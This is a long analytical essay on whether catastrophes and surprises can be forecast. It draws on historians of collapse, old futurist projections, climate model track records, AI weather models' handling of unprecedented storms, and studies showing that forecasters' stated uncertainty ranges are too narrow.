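The world historian William McNeill suggested in *Control and Catastrophe in Human Affairs* (1989) that when people learn to control small disasters, they make larger ones possible. For example, levees along the Mississippi stop the ordinary floods, but the silt that the river used to spread over the plain then settles on its bed. The water rises, and engineers have to build the levees higher. Eventually the river runs above the surrounding land, and when a levee breaks, the flood is worse than any the plain had before. The same thing happened on the Yellow River in China over many centuries. McNeill thought that better coordination of the economy might create new weaknesses in the same way, and wondered whether there was a law of the "conservation of catastrophe".

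If catastrophe were conserved, control would leave the total harm unchanged. Suppose yearly floods each do one unit of damage, and a levee replaces them with one flood every 50 years. If that flood does 50 units of damage, the total is the same as before. If it does 20, the levee has prevented 30 units of damage, even though the worst flood is 20 times as bad. The record for natural disasters so far looks more like the second case. They killed several hundred thousand people in an average year of the 1920s and 1930s, and well under 100,000 in recent decades, even though the population is much larger. One enormous disaster could change that average.

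Stephen Davies, a historian at the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, applies a similar idea to whole civilisations. In *From Regions to the World*, Davies (2024) defines a crisis as the breakdown or near-breakdown of a society's economic, social and political systems. Rome, Parthia, the Kushan Empire and Han China all suffered one in the third century. Epidemics and a changing climate affected all four, but Davies counts four separate crises because their economies were not integrated. The collapse of the Classic Maya cities some centuries later did not affect the rest of the world.

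A global crisis can happen only in a global system, so Davies looks at how far trade, money, people and ideas travel, and at how much of daily life depends on long-distance exchange. In his account, the first truly global financial panic came in 1873 and the first undoubted global crisis lasted from 1914 to 1945. He thinks an integrated world is less likely to suffer a general crisis than the separate civilisations of the past were, because it is richer and more inventive. But such a crisis would now be far more severe, and he doubts that the world would recover from a complete collapse.

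Davies thinks wars between great powers, financial panics and revolutions have already become rarer and more damaging. The evidence for this is thin. Two world wars are too few to establish a trend, because an occasional enormous war is to be expected anyway if the sizes of wars have a fat tail. For finance, Bordo, Eichengreen and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Is the Crisis Problem Growing More Severe?* (2001). Crises had been about twice as frequent since 1973 as in the decades before 1914, with little sign that they had become longer or costlier. The paper predates the 2008 crisis, which fits Davies's account better.

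He also points out that even a small risk approaches certainty if it recurs often enough. If the risk of a crisis is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Nobody knows p, but at 0.5% a year the chance passes one half after about 140 years, and at 0.05% after about 1,400. The chance need not approach certainty if people keep reducing the risk fast enough.

Part of Davies's reasoning comes from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity (Roman 2023, *Theories and Models*). Societies solve problems by adding officials, rules, specialists and infrastructure. The early additions bring large benefits and later ones bring less, until a further addition uses more resources than it yields. Suppose C units of complexity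 use C units of resources and yield 10√C. The net gain is 16 at 4 units of complexity, peaks at 25 at 25 units, and falls to zero at 100. A society at 90 units is much more complex than one at 25, but its net gain is only about 5, so it has almost nothing to spare when the harvest fails.

This helps explain why the size of a shock is a poor guide to the damage it does. Davies contrasts the volcanic eruption of 536, which cooled the planet by as much as 2.7°C, with the wet, cold weather that set off the European famine of 1315–17. The weather of 1315 was much less extraordinary, but by then Europe's population had reached the limit of what its land and farming methods could support. Roman questions explanations that blame a collapse on a single drought, invasion or epidemic, because most societies had survived many such events before the one that supposedly destroyed them, and had often become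 more complex in response.

Tainter's theory does not give a clear prediction for a global civilisation. He argued that full collapse is unlikely where every society has complex neighbours, because they step in when one begins to fail. Davies answers that a larger system also has more problems to pay for, and that the costs of energy, health care, pensions and infrastructure may all fall due at once. Nobody has measured the returns to complexity well enough to say whether the modern world is nearer to 25 units or to 90. Davies's example of decline is weak. He says that health systems coped worse with COVID-19 than with the equally serious influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19, against usual estimates of one to four million deaths for each earlier pandemic.

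### Forecasters who took surprise seriously

In *The Coming Dark Age*, the Italian engineer Roberto Vacca (1971) argued that large technical systems, such as power grids, telephone networks, road traffic and water supply, were "continuously outgrowing ordered control". The book followed the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Vacca did not think that the failure of one system would bring down a great city, but he feared that several might fail there by chance at the same time and set off a wider breakdown.

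He expected a dark age to begin between 1985 and 1995. It would start in the United States, or perhaps in Japan, reach Europe about five years later and last for roughly a century. The population of the most developed countries might halve, with some 450 million deaths. He also rejected the nearly unanimous forecast that the world would have at least six billion people in 2000, because he expected the breakdown to halt population growth.

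None of this happened. The population passed six billion as projected, and the rich countries were richer in 1995 than in 1970. In notes added in 2000, Vacca admitted he had been wrong about the population and the dark age, and called it a "grievous mistake" to have been so definite about the date. He still believed in the danger but no longer thought anyone could predict when it would arrive. Failures of the kind he described continued. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but most had it back within a couple of days.

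Vacca's fear of simultaneous failures is reasonable only if one failure causes the next. If power, transport and communications each failed independently on one day in a hundred, all three would fail together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, drew up a "surprise-free" projection of the next 33 years in their essay for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of *Daedalus*. They extended the trends that seemed to grow smoothly out of the present and chose the specific outcome that seemed least surprising. Then they listed what they had left out, including invasion, revolution, pestilence, economic depression and a China whose economy grew by 10% a year.

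Kahn and Wiener did not expect the world to follow this projection. Between 1900 and 1933 there had been a world war, the fall of five dynasties and the Great Depression. Between 1933 and 1966 there had been a second world war, the end of most colonial rule and a Chinese atomic bomb. They doubted that anyone would have predicted most of this, and wrote that 33 years without many surprises would be "very surprising".

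An outcome can be as likely as any other and still be very unlikely. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with independent quantities that are each equally likely to turn out low, central or high. Ten such quantities have 3^10 possible combinations, so the chance that all ten take their central values is one in 59,049.

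The surprise-free projection did well on some quantities and badly on politics. It put world population in 2000 at 6.4 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. For the American economy, Kahn and Wiener gave a range from under $1.5 trillion to nearly $4 trillion in 1965 dollars. The outcome, about $2.2 trillion, was within the range but far below their best estimate, which was near the top. Their table for 2000 still included the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. China's economy grew by about 10% a year in the last two decades of the century. Kahn and Wiener had named this as a possible surprise but left it out because their method required them to, so it was not an unknown unknown.

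The essay also listed 100 technical innovations as almost certain by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. In the book version, Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. If they meant that 90–95 of the 100 would come true, they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser favours that reading but notes that the wording is ambiguous, many items were vague, and nobody asked other experts at the time for a comparison.

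The failed forecasts include human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives, changes that never came. These failures fit poorly with the view that the world keeps changing faster than forecasters expect. The economist John Kay observes that someone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more change than occurred, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

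Vaclav Smil, a Canadian geographer who writes on energy, argues that "we should abandon all detailed quantitative point forecasts", such as those of total energy demand 20 years ahead (quoted in *Energy Futures*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*). He would keep contingency plans, and policies that bring benefits even if the assessment behind them proves wrong.

According to The New York Review of Books, Smil's *Global Catastrophes and Trends* (2008) put the chance of another influenza pandemic within 50 years at virtually 100%, but declined to say how severe it would be. The next one began within a year or so. Smil put the chance of a war large enough to transform world history over the same period at no less than about 15%, and most likely around 20%. He counted five such wars in the previous two centuries. At a constant rate, we would expect 1.25 wars every 50 years, and the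 chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−1.25), or 71%. A figure as low as 20% makes sense only if the world since 1945 differs from the world before it, for example because of nuclear weapons, so even a forecaster who relies on history has to decide which part of it still applies.

### Four claims in one argument

Writers who make this case draw on four claims, often without separating them: history has no comparable case, large changes cross thresholds, a system with more parts has more chances to produce something rare, and tighter links let one failure spread through the whole system. Any of these could be true without the others, and they have different implications for how often surprises happen and how large they are.

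The political scientist Brian Klaas argues in *Fluke* (2024) that past patterns are useful only while their causes stay the same, and that they apply less and less in a fast-changing world. He contrasts hunter-gatherers, whose days were uncertain but whose world hardly changed between generations, with modern people, whose days are regular but whose world changes completely within a lifetime. Energy modellers have relied too much on past patterns. A study of old American forecasts, which Berkeley Lab summarises, found that modellers often assume their main inputs will stay close to historical values even when they are modelling an unprecedented future.

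Without comparable cases, a forecaster can say very little. Roman discusses a rule from the astrophysicist J. R. Gott, which assumes only that people are not observing a thing at a special moment in its life. Under that assumption, there is a 95% chance that its remaining lifespan is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. An integrated world civilisation about 250 years old would therefore have a 95% chance of lasting between 6 and 9,750 more years. That range is too wide to be useful for planning, and Roman thinks recent rapid change makes even the rule's one assumption questionable.

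However, earlier generations also thought their age was unprecedented. In the discussions printed in *Toward the Year 2000*, 33 years before J. R. McNeill's book, the sociologist Daniel Bell said that a change in scale produces "a very different kind of situation". Bell's generation was right that the scale of its world was new, and so were the generations before it. By Vacca's figures, the world had 800 million people in 1750, 1.2 billion in 1850 and 2.4 billion in 1950. Scale has been unprecedented for more than two centuries, including both the calm years before 1914 and the three terrible decades after. It can't by itself explain why some periods bring disaster and others don't, but it is a reason to distrust narrow forecast ranges in any period.

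If a system has stayed within certain limits for centuries, we know that no threshold lies inside them, but not whether one lies beyond them. Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 on some scale, and the system has reached 4 without crossing it. The step to 5 has a one in six chance of crossing it. If nothing happens, the chance for the step to 6 is one in five, and it keeps rising with each safe step because the threshold must lie in the shrinking range that remains.

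The argument's weak point is its assumption that a threshold is within reach. Many systems respond smoothly over a wide range, and an unexpected result does not prove that a system has crossed a threshold. The record heat of 2023, for instance, has several possible explanations. Thresholds can also bring good surprises. Elder and colleagues note that solar power was largely absent from energy projections at the turn of the century and is now central to planning. Its costs had been falling for decades, but it spread quickly only once it could compete with other sources. The argument therefore supports J. R. McNeill's expectation of surprises better than it supports his pessimism about them, and it applies to a system only while that system is moving into unprecedented conditions.

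**More parts.** The chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than three standard deviations from its average, in either direction, is 0.27%. With N independent quantities, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9973^N

This is 2.7% for ten quantities, 13% for 50 and 49% for 250. Elder and colleagues give the 250-variable case and call 250 a relatively small number for a complex system. They add that N is the number of independent uncertainties in the world, not in the model, so simplifying the model doesn't lower it.

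The figure is probably too low because it assumes a normal curve. In the earlier example of errors about errors, a variable's true standard deviation was equally likely to be half or one and a half times the stated one. If that is true of each variable here, the chance of at least one such outcome is 99.7% with 250 variables and about 50% with only 30.

Small surprises can go unnoticed because they can cancel out. Suppose a country's output is the sum of 250 equal industries, each with a standard deviation of 20%. An industry that lands three standard deviations low loses 60% of its output, which is a disaster for its workers but lowers the national total by only 0.24%. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 20%/√250, or about 1.3%, so it is much more predictable than any of its parts. The sizes of the parts matter as well as their number. If one industry makes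 up a fifth of the economy, the same 60% loss takes 12% off the total.

Adding parts to a system brings more surprises only if the parts are independent. Elder and colleagues warn that real variables are often correlated or bounded, which lowers the effective number of variables. Doubling 250 independent variables raises the chance of an extreme outcome from 49% to 74%, but adding 250 exact copies doesn't change it. A growing civilisation adds new technologies and industries, but it also makes them less independent by tying them to the same banks, fuels and shipping routes.

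This is why the claim about parts and the claim about tighter links support opposite conclusions. The 250 variables in the table stay the same, and only the way they move together changes.

| How the 250 variables move | Chance that at least one lands beyond three standard deviations | Number beyond it when that happens, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 49% | 1.4 |
| In 25 groups of ten, each moving as one | 6.5% | 10.3 |
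| All as one | 0.27% | 250 |

The average number of extreme outcomes is about 0.67 in every row, but linking the variables makes surprises rarer and larger. If the variables stand for regions of the world, the top row resembles the separate civilisations of the third century, and the bottom row resembles the single civilisation that Davies describes. The result fits the pattern that Davies and William McNeill describe, and it shows that closer connection does not by itself have to make surprises more frequent.

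Unlike the links in this example, real links can raise or lower the total, because they let both trouble and help pass between regions. Which effect is stronger depends on how firms, banks and grids connect. Dirk Helbing and others study network models of these connections. Equal totals would not mean equal harm either, because a region can get food and credit from its neighbours if it fails alone, but not if 250 regions fail together.

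Rare, large crises are also harder to learn from. If the yearly risk of a crisis is 0.27%, the chance of 70 years without one is 83%. If the risk is 1%, nearly four times as high, that chance is still 49%. Seventy years without a crisis therefore provide hardly any basis for choosing between the two risk estimates.

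## The case for relying on models

Defenders of models accept that the future may have no precedent, and see this as a reason to use models. Someone who extends a past trend has to assume that its causes will stay the same, whereas a modeller can change one cause and calculate the effect. This defence is strongest for climate physics and weaker for energy systems and economies.

### Wrong assumptions or wrong equations

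In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues ran a climate model on three scenarios for future greenhouse gases. They called the middle one, Scenario B, "perhaps the most plausible of the three". *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) found that its projection overstated the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54%.

However, Scenario B also assumed too much pollution, particularly methane and halocarbons, the group of chemicals that includes chlorofluorocarbons. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict chlorofluorocarbons, and no climate model could have calculated how well they would comply. Climate scientists measure the combined heating effect of such pollutants as forcing, in watts per square metre. Forcing in Scenario B grew 27% faster than it actually did. Dividing the ratio of modelled to observed warming, 1.54,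 by the same ratio for forcing, 1.27, gives 1.21, so the model produced about 21% too much warming for each unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues found this error to be within the margin of uncertainty.

This calculation is useful for judging the model, but it wouldn't have helped a planner who relied on Scenario B. Whatever the cause of the error, the planner would have prepared for about one and a half times the actual warming. Defenders can answer that planners should look at all the scenarios. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists update every year, gives an observed trend since 1984 of 0.23°C a decade, which is between the low scenario's 0.15°C and Scenario B's 0.29°C.

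People use projections as forecasts, and this can have large consequences in energy, where the world invests more than $3 trillion a year. Elder and colleagues argue that readers can mistake a technology's inclusion in a projection for evidence that it is feasible, and they give biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture as examples.

A modeller could also abuse the defence by blaming every miss on the assumptions, which would make the projection impossible to refute. Scientists can test Hansen's projection by measuring both forcing and temperature and comparing their ratio with the model's. Energy modellers have no equally stable ratio to check. Their assumptions include costs, policies and public acceptance, which are much of what a planner wants to know.

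### Fifty years of climate projections

Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001, 14 from 11 papers and three from the first three assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They compared each projection with observations from its publication to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that was earlier. They counted a projection as a match if the 95% range for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero.

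Ten of the 17 matched. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

The team then allowed for the forcing that actually occurred. They did not rerun the old models. Instead, they calculated how much warming each projection, and the real world, implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. By this measure 14 of the 17 matched.

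The improvement from 10 to 14 is less impressive than it looks, partly because past forcing is itself uncertain, which widens the margin of error in the second comparison and makes a match easier. The team also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change in temperature. The average was 0.69 in both comparisons.

Some of the early projections were also partly lucky. Several modellers in the 1970s assumed that the air warmed at once in response to forcing, but the ocean absorbs heat and delays the warming. They also left out every pollutant except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low and partly cancelled the first error. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had the second-best score for temperature, 0.91, but it was one of the three that failed once the team allowed for forcing.

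RealClimate (2019) nevertheless concluded that current models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". The IPCC's 1990 projection is better evidence for this than Mitchell's. It assumed that forcing would grow 55% faster than it did, and correcting for that error raised its score from 0.63 to 0.86.

Nic Lewis, a critic of climate models, objects that matching past warming is unsurprising when modellers already knew most of it. That is a fair objection to the models Lewis (2023) was discussing, which dated from about 2011 and were compared with the warming since 1970. It is a weak objection to the 2020 test, which counts only the years after each model was published. Modellers in the early 1970s were even working when the world seemed to have been cooling.

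All 17 projections concern the same quantity on the same planet, and three of them are Hansen's scenarios, so they are far from 17 independent successes. The test also covers only central estimates, and a model can get the warming about right even if its stated range is too narrow.

Hausfather has since compared newer models with temperatures up to 2025, in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. For the period since 1970, models run in about 2004 simulated warming at almost exactly the observed rate, on average. Warming was roughly 10% too fast in models from about 2011 and roughly 23% too fast in those from about 2020, because some of the newest are too sensitive to carbon dioxide. For trends starting in the early 2000s, the two older generations simulated too little warming. Hausfather thinks it is too early to say how much of the recent acceleration, which includes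 the record heat of 2023 and 2024, will last.

The older models' timing still looks accurate. On average, those from 2004 and 2011 reach 1.5°C of warming around 2030. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026) estimates human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years.

### Conditions nobody has seen

Physical laws still hold in unprecedented conditions. Energy was conserved in the last ice age and will be conserved in a much warmer world, so a modeller can use the same equation for both. This answers part of the historians' argument about unprecedented scale. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* describes how Ning Lin and Kerry Emanuel applied the idea to tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). They combined physical models with past data to estimate the chance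 of storm surges higher than any on record. They call such events "gray swans" because they are foreseeable but nobody has observed one.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model without physical equations predicts tropical cyclones unlike those in its training data. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that learns from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state.

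Researchers trained one version of a weather model on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which took out nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. The removed moments made up a quarter of the data, so they trained a third version with a random quarter missing and the strong storms left in. They then had each version forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

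The first and third versions did fairly well, although they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones failed. Its storms began to intensify, but the intensification slowed near the lowest tropical pressure in its training data. When the team started it from a storm already stronger than that, it forecast weakening. For Hurricane Lee, which reached Category 5 in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong.

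The same version forecast storm tracks, weaker cyclones and ordinary global weather about as well as the full version, so the usual average scores would not have revealed the problem. Versions trained without strong storms from only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific still had some success forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from storms in the other ocean.

Sun and colleagues did not test a physical model for comparison. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared learned and physical models on about 249,000 local records of heat, cold and wind in 2020. Most of the learned models forecast ordinary weather better than the leading physical model, but the physical model was better on the records. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather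 broke the record.

Learned models have improved quickly since then. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on global weather and nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which beats leading physical models at predicting storms' track and strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that other recent learned models predict tracks better than a physical ensemble but still underestimate peak winds. Two learned models forecast Dubai's 2024 rainstorm, which brought nearly twice the heaviest local rain in their training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to similar storms elsewhere in the data, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

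Physical laws cover only part of what global modellers calculate. Climate modellers use approximate formulas for clouds and adjust them to observations. Economists have no law that determines how much damage 5°C of warming would do, and energy modellers have none for the price of batteries in 2050. Both groups rely on curves fitted to past data, so their models have much the same weakness in new conditions as FourCastNet.

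### Why averages can be easier to predict

A climate model can get the average warming about right even if it puts every storm in the wrong place. Weather forecasters have to predict where a storm will be, and five days ahead the cyclone model that Alet and colleagues built is off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physical system. Climate modellers calculate how the averages shift when the planet gains heat faster than it loses it, not where a storm will be on a given day in 2050. Storms and currents mostly move heat around the planet, while the total depends on how much sunlight the planet absorbs and how much heat it radiates to space.

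The imaginary fish pond from the hawkmoth debate is similar. Nobody can predict a particular week far ahead, but under the forecaster's equation the long-run average is 0.5 from almost any starting value. The standard deviation is 0.35 for single weeks and only 0.011 for averages over 1,000 weeks.

Long periods also make a trend easier to see. Suppose the world warms by 0.2°C a decade, and natural variation adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1°C each year. In 95% of cases, the measured trend would then be between about 0.08 and 0.32°C a decade over 15 years, and between about 0.18 and 0.22°C a decade over 56 years. Real variation persists from one year to the next, so the true ranges are wider.

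This is why the apparent slowdown in warming between 1998 and 2012 was weak evidence against the models. Hausfather attributes the slowdown partly to natural variation and partly to a switch from ships to buoys for measuring ocean temperature. The slowdown largely vanished in later years. Future Earth's 2013 essay *In praise of models* calls projections of global trends over 30 years or more sound, but expresses less confidence in projections of regional changes or of fluctuations over 10 to 15 years.

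Averaging does not remove an error that all the parts share. For example, RealClimate reports that early climate models made Arctic sea ice much too stable, and that the modelled trend in its total area became about right only after several generations of models. The world economy is also a total, but it has no equivalent of the planet's heat balance to hold it to a value that economists can calculate.

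### Explanations in place of forecasts

In their 2026 paper, Elder and colleagues accept that long-range energy projections are unreliable and propose that modellers use energy models as diagnostic tools. Suppose a model shows 20–50% more onshore wind power being built when a government takes on some of the investors' risk. Elder and colleagues would have the modeller find out why, rather than present the result as a forecast of the policy's effect or as advice to adopt it. The reason might be that lower risk reduces the interest rate on loans, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. A banker can check that explanation without knowing anything about the model.

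They ask modellers to vary the uncertain inputs and equations to learn where a result stops holding. They also ask modellers to try to disprove their own explanation, for example by checking whether the result comes from a programming error or disappears with a different but reasonable set of data. Finally, they ask modellers to publish the explanation and its limits in plain language.

In one example, a model favoured nuclear plants that could store heat. The researchers looked at how the plants ran hour by hour and found that they stored heat around midday, when solar power was cheap, and used it in a larger turbine when demand was high, replacing expensive batteries. An engineer can test whether a real plant could do this.

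An explanation often gives the direction of an effect but not its size. A government deciding how many power lines to build needs to know whether cheaper loans would increase wind power by 5% or 50%. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that officials often want a simple recommendation quickly, and say they know of no study, including their own, that does all three things.

### Judgement without a model

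A government that rejects a model still has to decide, and will then rely on somebody's judgement. In the quiz experiments that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. If the errors were normally distributed and unbiased, the ranges would have needed to be at least 2.4 times as wide to contain the right answer 90% of the time, because a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations to each side and a 50% range extends 0.67.

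Other experiments asked people to choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and to give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. They were again too confident. Moore and Healy consider this design less informative because someone who is too sure of an answer is also overrating their own performance, and the researcher can't separate the two. Some ways of wording questions make people less overprecise, but none that Moore and Healy review makes their ranges too wide.

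These results show that unaided judgement is poor, but not that models are better. The participants answered general-knowledge questions, and no model competed with them. Professional economic forecasts are a closer test. People also choose the ranges for a model's parameters, so their overprecision can end up in its results. One clear advantage of a model over unaided judgement is that its assumptions are written down, so a critic can find the parameter whose range is too narrow and run the model again.

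### What a range that is too wide costs

Ranges can be too wide as well as too narrow, so simply doubling all of them is not a solution. A standard score for 90% ranges penalises both width and misses. It is the width of the range plus, if the truth falls outside, 20 times the distance by which the range missed. Lower scores are better. The table gives average scores when the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

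| Range | Contains the truth | Width | Average penalty for misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the right width | 59% | 1.64 | 4.62 | 6.27 |
| Right width | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| Twice the right width | 99.9% | 6.58 | 0.01 | 6.58 |

By this rule, a range twice the right width is slightly worse than one half the right width. In practice, the consequences of the two errors are often less even. If engineers build a levee too high, they waste money, but if they build it too low, people may drown, so they have good reason to prefer a range that is too wide to one that is too narrow.

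Wide ranges can also lead people to ignore a model. Elder and colleagues warn that some decision-makers lose trust in models and dismiss them entirely when they learn how far projections have missed. Future Earth's essay cites James Painter, a journalist turned academic, who argues that people easily use uncertainty to justify doing nothing. Painter would rather people spoke of risk, as insurers do, because doing so more often leads to action.

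Uncertainty is a reason to do more when harm rises steeply. DICE's damage curve puts the cost of 3°C of warming at 3.1% of world output. If 3°C is only the average of the possible outcomes, the expected damage is higher, because the hotter outcomes add more damage than the cooler ones remove. The expected damage is 3.4% if the standard deviation is 1°C and 4.5% if it is 2°C. If modellers exaggerated the uncertainty, a government that did this calculation would spend too much on cutting emissions, while one that took the wide range as a sign of ignorance might spend nothing.

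## Whether forecasters' stated ranges have been too narrow

Researchers who checked old forecasts of population, energy and the economy have mostly found that the stated ranges were too narrow, by a factor of about 1.4 in the mildest cases and three or more in the worst. Economic forecasts for less than a year ahead are the main exception.

### Population and energy

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, checked two sets of projections against later figures. The United Nations made the first set in 1973, projecting the 1985 populations of 164 countries. The US government made the second in 1983, 1985 and 1987, each time projecting about 180 figures for energy production and use in 1990.

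Both sets gave a low, a central and a high value, but no probability. Shlyakhter assumed that the forecasters were 68% confident that the truth would lie between low and high, which makes half the distance between them one standard deviation. Suppose the projection for a country was 10 million people, with a range of 9.6 to 10.4 million, and the population turned out to be 11.2 million. The implied standard deviation is 0.4 million, so the projection missed by three standard deviations. If the ranges had been right and the errors normally distributed, only 0.27% of projections would have missed by at least that much.

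To explain why large misses were far more common than the stated ranges implied, Shlyakhter assumes that each projection's error is normally distributed, but that its true standard deviation is an unknown multiple, t, of the stated one. This is close to Taleb's idea of error about error. A miss of x stated standard deviations is then only x/t true ones. If the true standard deviation in the example was 1.2 million, t is 3, and the chance of a miss of at least 1.2 million was 32%.

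Since t varies from one projection to the next, Shlyakhter averages over it. He assumes that t is never below 1, because experts are mostly overconfident, and that larger values become rarer along half of a bell curve:

density of t ∝ e^(−(t − 1)²/(2u²)), for t > 1

The number u measures how overconfident the forecasters are as a group. If u is 0, the true spread always equals the stated one (t = 1) and the misses follow the normal curve. If u is 3, the true spread is more than three times the stated one in half of the projections.

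A very large miss needs a large t, but a large t is itself rare. For a given t, the chance of the miss shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/(2t²)), and the chance of such a t shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/(2u²)). The product is greatest when t² = ux, where it equals e^(−x/u). The exponent contains x, where the normal curve has x², so the tail is much fatter. For misses of three or more, when u is at least 1, Shlyakhter gives a simple approximation:

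chance of a miss of at least x ≈ e^(−x/(0.7u + 0.6))

A u of about 3 fitted both the population and the energy data. Shlyakhter also compared old measurements in nuclear and particle physics with later, more precise ones, and found a u of about 1. In 1961, physicists' estimate of the electron's mass was 3.3 of their stated standard deviations away from the modern value.

| Size of miss, in stated standard deviations | Normal curve | Physical measurements (u = 1) | Population and energy (u = 3) |
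|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.27% | 10% | 33% |
| 4 or more | 0.006% | 4.6% | 23% |
| 5 or more | 0.00006% | 2.1% | 16% |

With u = 3, the full calculation implies that the low-to-high range contains the true value about 30% of the time, instead of 68%.

The ranges look too narrow even if forecasters did not mean them to contain the true value 68% of the time. If they meant 90%, their record is worse than the table shows. If they meant 50%, misses at least three times half the width of the range should occur only 4% of the time, but the table shows 33%. A stronger objection is that the forecasters may not have attached any probability to their ranges. Forecasters often produce low and high values by rerunning a model with a different growth rate or another changed input. If these forecasters did the same, readers who treat their ranges as margins of error are partly to blame for the overconfidence.

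The fitted curve also leaves out the worst misses. Shlyakhter dropped every country whose population was more than ten stated standard deviations from the projection, which left 114 countries. His longer account, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), keeps 133 and attributes the extreme errors to causes such as unexpected migration and politically motivated misreporting. Even if only 31 countries missed by more than ten stated standard deviations, that is far more than the four or so that the formula with u = 3 would have predicted. In the 1983 energy projections, 47 of the 182 figures missed by more than 100 stated standard deviations, probably because their low and high values were almost the same.

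The energy misses fell about equally above and below the central projections, which suggests overprecision rather than bias. The 1987 projections were more accurate than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so large misses relative to the range were about as common. The ranges for totals of whole economic sectors were no better calibrated than those for their parts. A total may be easier to predict, but its range will still be poorly calibrated if forecasters narrow it too much.

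This evidence comes from only two outcome years, 1985 for population and 1990 for energy, and both are decades old. One unusual event could have made many projections wrong at once, although it would probably have pushed most of the energy figures in the same direction.

### Growth, inflation and share prices

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters is a cleaner test because forecasters state their own probabilities. Economists at banks and other companies have taken part since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which now runs the survey, gives them a list of intervals, such as inflation of 2.5–2.9%, and asks how likely each one is.

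Campbell and Moore (2024) analysed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. The Irish Times reports that the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. According to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), Campbell and Moore looked for patterns in one half of the data and checked them in the other. They found that the fault was again mainly overprecision, with little sign of optimism.

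These percentages give a rough estimate of how much too narrow the forecasts were. If the errors are normally distributed and the favoured interval lies in the middle of the forecast, an interval with a 53% chance of containing the outcome extends 0.72 standard deviations to each side, and one with a 23% chance extends 0.29. The true spread would then be about 2.5 times the stated one. However, counting hits doesn't distinguish an error of 0.1 percentage points from an error of five if both fall outside the interval.

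In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the size of forecasters' errors with the uncertainty they had stated. He fitted a probability curve to each forecaster's answers about US growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022, then divided the square of the eventual error by the curve's variance. The result should average one if forecasters are well calibrated and more than one if they are overconfident.

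For forecasts between one and two years ahead, the ratio averaged between two and four. Both quantities in the ratio are squared, so the ranges were too narrow by a factor of its square root, about 1.4 to 2. A range meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time would contain it about 76% of the time if it were too narrow by a factor of 1.4, and about 59% of the time if the factor were 2.

For forecasts less than a year ahead, the average was below one, so the economists were slightly more accurate than they expected to be. Much of the data for a year is already out by its last quarter, and many economists seem to have left more room for error than they needed.

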